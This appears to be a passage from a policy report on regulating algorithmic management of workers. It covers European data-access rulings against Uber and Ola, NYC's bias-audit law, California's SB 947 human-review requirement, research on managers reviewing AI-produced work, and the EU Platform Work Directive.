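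The third case concerned Ola's allocation of trips, its "fraud probability score" and the "earning profile" it kept on each driver. The court ordered Ola to disclose the scores and profiles, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023). Despite that title, these rulings were about access to data, not employment status. The court also rejected the argument that disclosure would endanger the platforms' security and trade secrets. The companies had to explain the main factors behind their decisions well enough for drivers to understand and challenge those decisions, but they did not have to hand over their source code.

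Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case involving two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The €584,000 equals 146 days of penalties at that daily rate. It is less clear whether Ola gave drivers everything the court ordered.

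### Scores and trade secrets at the Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice has since decided two cases that affect how national courts apply these rights. Both cases concerned consumer credit, but the same provisions also cover workers.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only produced a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the person might get no explanation from either company, because the agency would deny making the decision and the bank would not know how the agency calculated the score.

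The same problem arises when an employer buys a fraud or performance score from a vendor. Suppose the software flags 200 workers and managers dismiss 198 of them. The managers' signatures would not show whether they or the software had made the decisions. A court could ask what else the managers considered and why they spared the other two. The managers might also have agreed with the software because its score was accurate. An auditor could test this by asking experienced managers to judge the same cases without seeing the score.

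The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. For a Deliveroo rider, such an explanation might be that attending two more sessions would have kept them in the second group.

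The Court also held that a company that considers information a trade secret too sensitive to disclose must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy. A company therefore cannot withhold information simply by declaring its algorithm secret, though the worker may not receive all of it. This gives trade secrets somewhat more weight than Eurofound's account of the Amsterdam rulings suggests.

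A rider who receives an explanation of one decision might learn that two sessions made the difference, but not whether disabled riders miss more sessions or whether the company chose the threshold to discourage strikes. Answering those questions requires data on many riders and evidence about how the company designed the ranking.

### How long the cases took

| Case | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
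| Foodinho, first investigation | Inspection in July 2019 | Fine in June 2021, which a lower court annulled in 2022 and Italy's highest court revived in September 2023 |
| Deliveroo in Bologna | Claim in December 2019 | Ruling in December 2020 |
| Uber deactivations | Claim in 2020 | Appeal ruling in April 2023, penalties in October 2023 |
| Foodinho, second investigation | Inspection in December 2022 | Fine in November 2024 |
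| Amazon in Passo Corese | Inspection on 9 February 2026 | Ban on 24 February 2026 |

The Amazon case shows that a regulator can use urgent powers to act within about two weeks. The ban was easier to justify quickly because the problem was visible in the notes, and the wider investigation continued afterwards. Working out how a score affects thousands of riders takes longer, and companies can appeal.

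Companies also keep changing their software. Deliveroo withdrew its ranking eight weeks before the Bologna ruling, and Foodinho abolished its scoring system six months after its second fine. Legal pressure may have prompted these changes, and they may have helped riders. But a finding about an old system is weak evidence about its replacement, which a company may need only a few weeks to introduce. When Foodinho complained that the second investigation duplicated the first, the Garante replied that it covered a later period and new practices, including facial recognition. If regulators couldn't investigate later conduct separately, one fine could protect a company from scrutiny of everything it did afterwards.

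A new Italian decree implementing the EU's Platform Work Directive may simplify some cases. It voids any decision by an algorithm to deactivate a worker's account, except for short security suspensions, according to Open's *Rider, stop ai licenziamenti decisi dagli algoritmi* (2026). In *Più tutele per rider e lavoratori gestiti da piattaforme digitali*, the Italian news site Key4biz reports that the Garante had asked for clearer coordination with labour inspectors so that companies would not be penalised twice for the same conduct.

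Coordination could also help investigators deal with software that changes during a case. At the start of a case, a regulator or court could order the company to preserve each version of its scoring software, along with the data and settings it used. Investigators could then rerun old decisions after the company had replaced the system, and run the same cases through the new version to check whether the fault remained.

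## New York City's bias audit law

New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain hiring and promotion tools, and a new one every year. In the Italian and Dutch cases, outsiders could examine a company's software only after someone had complained or investigated. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only the screening of job applicants and of employees seeking promotion, not software that assigns tasks, sets pay or dismisses people. It would therefore not apply to Uber's pricing, Amazon's speed warnings or Deliveroo's ranking of riders. But according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. Academics and state auditors have since examined how employers and the city responded.

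### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if the output substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that condition narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

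Suppose an employer decides promotions by giving a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a manager's opinion 30 per cent each. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the other two factors. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, although the software still affects who gets promoted.

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* criticised a draft of the rules on similar grounds. The research institute pointed out that people usually make the final hiring decision after software has sorted and scored the applicants. The final rules partly meet this objection by requiring audits even of tools that only screen résumés at an early stage. An employer can still avoid the law by describing the score as one factor among several.

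### Who may audit and what employers must publish

The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a material financial interest in either. The employer can ask the vendor to arrange the audit, and the auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and how often the tool selected or favoured them. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and explain which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide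 one unless another law requires it.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law is somewhat unclear about how to count violations.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 28 of 100 from another, the second group's impact ratio is 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

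American regulators and courts often compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating and deserves investigation. The 0.70 in the example would raise concern but would not prove discrimination. With only 100 applicants in each group, a tool that treated both groups identically would produce a gap this large by chance just under 10% of the time.

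Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and still comply with the law.

A low ratio can have consequences under other laws. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that in December 2025 New York State expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and that a less discriminatory alternative would not suffice. At the federal level, by contrast, an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such claims low priority.

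### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool selects people who can do the job. If two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would do the job well, any tool that selects 40 people from each group has an impact ratio of 1, however many of the people it selects would do the job well.

| Tool | Capable people selected, group A | Capable people selected, group B | Impact ratio |
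|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Picks accurately in both groups | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Picks accurately only in group A | 40 | 20 | 1.00 |

The random tool gets a perfect ratio even though it is useless to the employer. The third tool also gets a perfect ratio, although a capable applicant has an 80 per cent chance of selection in group A and a 40 per cent chance in group B. To tell these tools apart, an auditor would need evidence of how well people perform in the job, which the law does not require.

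When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide differences among the top scorers. If two groups have 100 applicants each and 50 in each score above the median, the ratio of their shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from one group, applicants from the other group are a quarter as likely to get an interview.

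Pooling employers' data can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose a large employer selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, while a small one using the same tool selects 40 of 100 from one group and 20 of 100 from the other. The ratio between the two groups' selection rates is 0.50 at the small employer but 0.95 in the pooled data. The small employer may rely on the pooled audit as long as it contributed its data.

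The calculation also omits applicants whose sex or race is unknown, although the summary must give their number. In one of the city's examples, they make up about 9 per cent of everyone the tool assessed. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they explain why and give the group's size and selection rate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits had left out 20 per cent of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. Ratios from small samples are unreliable, but the exemption means the audits provide the least information about some of the groups most at risk of discrimination.

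The law does not require auditors to test for discrimination by age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to the law's categories could have missed that discrimination. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also lets employers exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the choice, and largely lets auditors decide how to gain access to a system and what evidence to collect.

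### The search for audits and notices

Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the results may not apply to shops, warehouses or restaurants.

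| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The figures do not mean that 95 per cent broke the law. An employer that posted no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might never have heard of the law, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Employers can also email notices to applicants, and the students would not have seen these because they did not apply.

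The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find nothing can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. This happens because employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them. Whether it applies often depends on how much weight managers give a score, which a job seeker can't observe. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

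Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published fell below 0.80. But in a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several firms also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.80, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

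Employers have a reason to publish selectively, since a fine may cost less than a lawsuit that uses their own audit as evidence. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence of how fair the city's hiring tools are. More audits have appeared since, and Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024. But a larger collection has the same problem if employers still choose what to post.

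### Whether the audited firm should pay the auditor

One argument for the law is that it created a market for audits of hiring software, which had not been compulsory before. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do the most good by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This reduces the use of unaudited software but may not reduce discrimination, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who take over.

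In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas, built to run the tests the law requires. While building it, they found problems with the law's data requirements, its demographic categories and the impact ratio itself. Automation should make audits cheaper, but employers who can get a narrow measure calculated cheaply may have little reason to buy a more thorough audit.

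The main objection to this market is that the audited employer, or its vendor, usually chooses and pays the auditor. The independence rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client, but an auditor who reports bad results may still lose next year's contract. In other fields, such as air-quality monitoring, researchers have found third-party auditors supplying false data. Wright and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in New York. The high published ratios don't settle the question, because even if every auditor were honest, employers could produce the same pattern by withholding audits with bad results.

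Limited access also weakens the audits. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's model or training data. Even an honest auditor may therefore have to accept the data that the client or vendor supplies.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

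Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, public posting and the independence of auditors. DCWP did not agree to investigate all of them. The gap between the two counts is still striking because all 32 companies had published audits. Neither count includes companies that used a covered tool and published nothing, and those companies may be the worse offenders.

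DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which were rare. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. DCWP also made little use of its investigation procedures or the city's technology office, which could have helped it assess the audits.

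DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants may not know that software assessed them and their complaints may go to the wrong office. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

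Sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement permissible. The law lets the city go to court to correct any violation and does not require a complaint first, which favours the Comptroller's reading.

### What the city has done since

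Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to DCWP's staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The division could supply some of the expertise that earlier reviews of bias audits lacked.

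On 1 October 2026 DCWP and two other city agencies warned that organisations that rely on an algorithm remain responsible for breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The mayor has also proposed a law that would let workers and non-profit organisations sue over unlawful business practices. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

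The enforcement cases that WilmerHale describes concern pay, so they don't show whether DCWP now checks bias audits more carefully. The largest is a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged underpayment and late payment of more than 260,000 workers. It requires DoorDash to support a system that lets workers send trip details directly to DCWP, whose analysts can then look for violations. Delivery workers can report their own work and pay, but rejected job applicants usually don't know their own score or how the software treated anyone else.

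## California's rule that a human must confirm automated dismissals

New York City's law covers hiring and promotion. California has since passed a law on discipline and dismissal that relies on a human reviewer inside the company instead of an outside auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee based solely on software's output. If they rely primarily on the output, a person must corroborate it before they act.

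### What the statute requires

The bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spam filters. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer-rating systems could qualify. A plain rule, such as a warning after three late arrivals, is harder to classify, because a court might see it as either data analytics or calculation.

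The statute does not define "primarily", and it has no test like New York's, which compares the weight of a score with the weight of other criteria. An employer that does not rely primarily on the score owes the worker no review, notice or data under this law, so, like employers in New York, it has a reason to play down the score's weight. The burden of proof limits this tactic. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the clause that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording apparently left over from earlier drafts, and an employer might argue that it does not cover dismissals.

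The reviewer may corroborate the output with the data behind it "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The statute's examples of such information include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and witness interviews. Because of the word "or", reviewers can comply by checking only the software's data, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that they must provide their own evidence. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it but could still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

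The worker receives a written notice only when the employer announces the decision. In it, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, identify a contact person, and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employer need not include the score, the reviewer's name or the reviewer's reasons. On request, the employer must also provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the worker's own data, which may contain much less than a copy would. The law does not require the reviewer to hear from the worker, although the Amsterdam court had counted Uber's failure to do so against the company.

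### Who is covered and who can enforce it

The law excludes gig workers because it protects only employees, whereas earlier drafts protected "workers", including independent contractors. It has no clause specifically exempting gig workers, although National Law Review (2026) describes it as having a "specific carveout" for them. A driver whom Uber treats as a contractor gets no protection when the company closes their account, unless a court decides that the driver is an employee. Unionised workers can also lose the law's protection if their collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A narrow exemption covers some aircraft and defence work.

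The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. According to National Law Review, employees cannot sue for their own losses, such as lost wages, but can sue for penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, lists reinstatement among the Commissioner's remedies. The statute does not mention reinstatement, though it lets the Commissioner use existing labour-law procedures and order temporary relief.

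A $500 penalty may be too small to make employers review dismissals carefully. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $100. An employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of having to pay exceeded one in five. The possibility of punitive damages and legal fees makes skipping it riskier, but the worker would have to suspect a violation and persuade somebody to pursue it.

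### The 2025 veto and the changes that followed

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It covered hiring, promotion, dismissal and most other employment decisions, and required employers to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before using it, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools. He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as a system's primary input, because ratings can help employers reward good staff.

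State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, dropped the advance notices and the ban on customer ratings. Legislators then weakened the new bill further in 2026. Mondaq's *Can AI Fire Your Employees?* describes a draft that would have let individual workers sue. The table compares a later draft with the law Newsom signed.

| | Draft of 16 June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
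| Reviewer's task | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate the output |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months of data primarily used | Description of the data used |
| Other details on request | The output, any corroborating evidence, the vendor's name and any impact assessments | None required |
| Predicting behaviour | No use in employment decisions | No predicting and punishing the use of legal rights |

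Sen. Jerry McNerney's descriptions of the bill changed too. When the Senate first approved it, his office's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) promised "human oversight and independent verification". By the final vote on 31 August, his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) promised only "human oversight and verification".

Without advance notice, a worker may first learn of a score after it has led to their dismissal, too late to correct it, though Newsom reasonably objected that workers might ignore all notices if they received one for every minor tool. The signed law also leaves a gap in the review by letting reviewers use online customer reviews as corroboration. If software marks down a waiter because of poor ratings, the reviewer could read the same customers' comments and treat them as confirmation.

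### California's privacy and discrimination rules

California law already requires the state's privacy agency to write rules governing people's rights to access information about businesses' automated decisions and to opt out of them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An opt-out can help a worker before a decision is made, whereas most rights under SB 947 begin afterwards. How much it helps depends on the exceptions in the agency's rules.

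Employers who give the notice SB 947 requires don't have to give substantially similar notices under other state laws. A business subject to California's main privacy law must still follow the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. A worker at a large company may therefore have privacy rights that SB 947 doesn't provide, but a city employee would have to rely on SB 947 because a city is not a business. Separate regulations in force since October 2025 apply anti-discrimination duties to employers' automated systems, according to CDF Labor Law.

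### What a reviewer could catch

Suppose a warehouse scores pickers on the items they scan per hour, as a percentage of a target of 100, and recommends dismissal for a weekly score below 80. One picker's record shows 2,660 items in 38 hours, or 70 an hour, so the score is 70. The picker is actually doing the job well, and the table lists four possible explanations for the low score.

| Fault | Score without the fault | Can the data behind the score reveal it? |
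|---|---|---|
| The software used a colleague's record | 91 | Yes, if the reviewer checks the badge number |
| It counted an eight-hour shift twice, so the picker worked only 30 hours | 89 | Yes, by adding up the shifts |
| The scanner failed to record a fifth of the items | 88 | Usually not |
| The target was for light goods, but the picker handled heavy ones, for which 72 an hour is reasonable | 97 | No |

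The first two faults leave contradictions in the data. With the faulty scanner, the picker handled 3,325 items but the system recorded only 2,660. A reviewer who repeats the calculation will get 70 again. To find the fault, they would need a stock count, a maintenance report or a conversation with the picker. If they could see other workers' data, they might also notice that everyone who used that scanner had a low score.

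The unfair target is harder to deal with because nothing in the score is false. A reviewer could block the score's use by calling it misleading, but might equally decide that the software had correctly compared 70 with 100. California's existing quota law gives some protection. According to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), it bars employers from disciplining workers for missing a quota that prevents them from taking their breaks. But a target that is too high for heavy goods could still be lawful if it leaves time for breaks.

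SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay, describes the human reviewer as checking "a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". The criticism is fair when the reviewer uses only those numbers, but the law allows the reviewer to use other information. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives a hypothetical example in which software flags an employee for chronic absence. The personnel file shows that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer may not use the flag.

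The employer has reasons to want most of these errors found. Dismissing a good picker because of a broken scanner is a measurement failure that also hurts the company. But if a harsh target is profitable, the dispute is a conflict of interest, and the reviewer works for the employer. The Amazon manager who treated a worker's time in the toilet as misconduct already knew where the worker had been, so better information would not have changed that decision.

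### How well people review the work of AI

Even a reviewer with the right information has to look at it carefully. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers check a document less carefully when they believe an "AI employee" wrote it. The researchers surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 managers completed an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check.

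Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the documents came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents did not differ between these three groups.

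Across the whole sample, the labels made no significant difference. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool reduced review accuracy by 16 per cent, from an F1 score of 0.44 to about 0.37. F1 combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. The share of errors caught fell from 37 per cent to about 30 per cent. Calling the author a human employee produced no comparable fall.

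Managers in this subgroup also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They were 22 points more likely to request another review, even though the researchers penalised requests from managers who had already caught most of the errors. A second review could partly make up for their weaker checking if the next reviewer were more careful, but it would add little protection if that reviewer also expected somebody else to find the errors.

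The subgroup result warrants caution. If its members submitted reviews at the same rate as everyone else, the subgroup contained about 160 of the 713 managers in the accuracy analysis, or about 55 for each label. Organisations also choose whether to put AI on their charts, so another difference between those that do and those that don't could explain the effect. However, Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI. The paper is preliminary, and three of its four authors work at Boston Consulting Group's research institute.

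The share of errors that managers missed may matter more for SB 947 than the effect of the label. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's work caught only 41 per cent of the errors. They were experienced, were reviewing familiar kinds of documents and knew they were in a study, but they were not deciding whether to dismiss anyone. A manager with one person's job at stake might take longer and notice more, or might notice less after checking dozens of recommendations that month.

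The Minecraft experiment on pay gives more direct evidence about personnel decisions. Human managers who saw an AI's recommendation gave the top rating less often than those who decided alone, but far more often than the AI did. The advice apparently influenced them, though they did not simply copy it. California's law depends on reviewers stopping wrongful dismissals, but neither experiment measured how often they do.

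### The arguments of employers and unions

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the June draft regulated low-risk uses of software, and that it would burden small businesses and expose them to costly lawsuits over any misstep. It also warned that the bill would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. The last argument has some merit, since a human reviewer can introduce prejudice as well as correct errors, for example by overturning recommendations only for people they like. The objections about cost apply less to the signed law, which covers fewer people and requires less of the reviewer and less in the notice.

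Unions and their allies replied that the bill lets employers keep their software but stops them from handing decisions about people's livelihoods to machines. They cited Amazon's speed quotas and a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20 per cent of those let it make final decisions without human input. The survey supports a ban on relying solely on software, but the Amazon example is weaker support for the signed law, because a human can accurately confirm that someone missed a harmful quota.

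In testimony published by CalMatters, McNerney said that people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion" should make these decisions. But the signed law does not require the reviewer to consider whether dismissal is proportionate. A reviewer could confirm that an employee was late five times without considering whether a warning would have been enough.

### When review is more than a signature

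To check a score, a reviewer needs information that does not come from it. A supervisor's evaluation may not be independent if the supervisor saw the score every week before writing the evaluation. In the warehouse example, a stock count would be independent, and so would the picker's own account, which the employer should hear before deciding. The human sign-off at Andon Market was not independent, because the company had prompted the recommendation it approved.

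The reviewer also needs enough time to examine this evidence, and the authority to reject a recommendation without justifying the rejection to the manager who wants the dismissal. If the target seems unfair, the reviewer should be able to suspend the case until someone who can change the target has examined it. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is accountable for each AI agent and setting minimum standards for high-stakes reviews. SB 947 requires neither, though CDF Labor Law advises employers to train reviewers and document each review.

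Employers should also record how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. A low rate could reflect accurate software or careless reviewing, and an employer could test which by adding invented cases with known faults to the reviewers' workload. Suppose a reviewer rejects 8 of 20 invented cases and 3 of 80 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to spot as the invented ones, and the three rejections were correct, the real cases probably included seven or eight faulty recommendations, and the reviewer approved four or five of them.

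## European Union rules on algorithmic management

The European Union's most detailed law on algorithmic management, the Platform Work Directive, applies only to platform work. The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but most missed the deadline. Employees in shops, warehouses and offices rely on more general laws, chiefly the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act's duties for employment systems start only in December 2027. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could fill some of the gaps.

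### Who the directive covers

Under the directive, a company is a digital labour platform if it provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Ride-hailing and food delivery companies clearly meet this definition. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the gig economy may also meet it. A cleaning firm that takes bookings through an app and uses software to assign its cleaners could count as a platform.

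The rules cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. A platform therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve the software's recommendations. Article 22 of the GDPR encourages that tactic because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

The directive also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the Commission estimated that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed. Classification matters because people who really are self-employed get the directive's rights over data and decisions but not its safety or consultation rights.

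### Banned data and required disclosures

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether someone will join a union. Platforms may not collect any data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, which would rule out the off-duty location tracking that Italian inspectors found in Foodinho's app. They also may not infer a worker's ethnic origin, health, disability, religion or union membership. A platform can compare a courier's selfie with that courier's stored photograph if data protection law allows it, but it can't identify someone by searching a database of faces.

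Under Article 8, a platform must ask workers and their representatives for their views when it assesses the risks its systems pose to personal data. It must then give the assessment to the workers' representatives.

Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers what its systems monitor, which decisions they make or support, and the main parameters and their relative importance. The platform must also list the grounds on which it suspends accounts or refuses payment. Workers must receive a concise version by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Their representatives must receive a detailed version before the platform starts using the system, and regulators can request it at any time.

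Deliveroo's riders in Bologna would have benefited from such a rule. The directive does not specify how precisely a platform must describe the relative importance of each factor. A platform might publish percentages, like those the Garante published for Glovo's score in Florence, or state only that completed orders count most.

### Evaluation and human oversight

Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how its systems' decisions affect workers, including whether they treat people equally, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff who oversee the systems need the training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing that job, which removes one reason to defer to the software. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act to prevent it and may have to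 change or stop using the system.

The ban on inferring sensitive characteristics makes part of this evaluation difficult. A platform that doesn't know which couriers are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority can't easily check whether its software treats them differently. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so the platform can compare couriers on those. For characteristics the ban covers, a union could survey couriers confidentially and compare their answers with their scores, without giving the platform anyone's details.

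### One courier's suspension

Suppose a courier earns €50 a day on average. Tall buildings disrupt her phone's signal, so the phone appears to be 400 metres from the customer's door when she marks three orders as delivered, and the software flags her for fraud. The table shows what happens in her case in a country that has adopted the directive's minimum rules.

| Day | What happens | Article |
|---|---|---|
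| 0 | A person, not the software, decides to suspend her account, and the platform gives her written reasons | 10 and 11 |
| 2 | She discusses the facts with a contact person at the platform | 11 |
| 3 | She, or a representative acting for her, requests a review | 11 |
| 17 | The platform's two weeks to send a substantiated written reply run out | 11 |
| Later | She can take the platform to court, which can order it to produce evidence | 18 and 21 |

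The written reasons help her because they show that the case against her is based on location data, which she can answer with customers' messages or a screenshot of the faulty map. By day 17, however, she may have lost €850. The directive doesn't require the platform to hear her before suspending her, to pay her while it reviews the decision, or to have a different person review it, so the employee who suspended her could be the one who replies.

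If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision, according to the text as first published in 2024. That deadline falls three days before the reply to her request is due. A mistaken suspension may not infringe her rights if her contract lets the platform suspend accounts on reasonable suspicion. If the suspension did infringe them, Article 18 entitles her to adequate compensation.

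Some self-employed people can't use Article 11 because it excludes "business users" covered by an earlier EU regulation on online marketplaces. That regulation has its own rules for reviewing decisions.

### Safety duties and access to experts

Article 12 comes closest to regulating the targets that platforms set for workers. Platforms must assess whether their systems could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and take preventive measures. They may not use the systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden, which found that German delivery riders averaged nearly one traffic accident a year, and about five in their first year on the job. A delivery deadline that riders can meet only by running red lights could breach Article 12 even if the platform's data are accurate and its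 explanation is clear.

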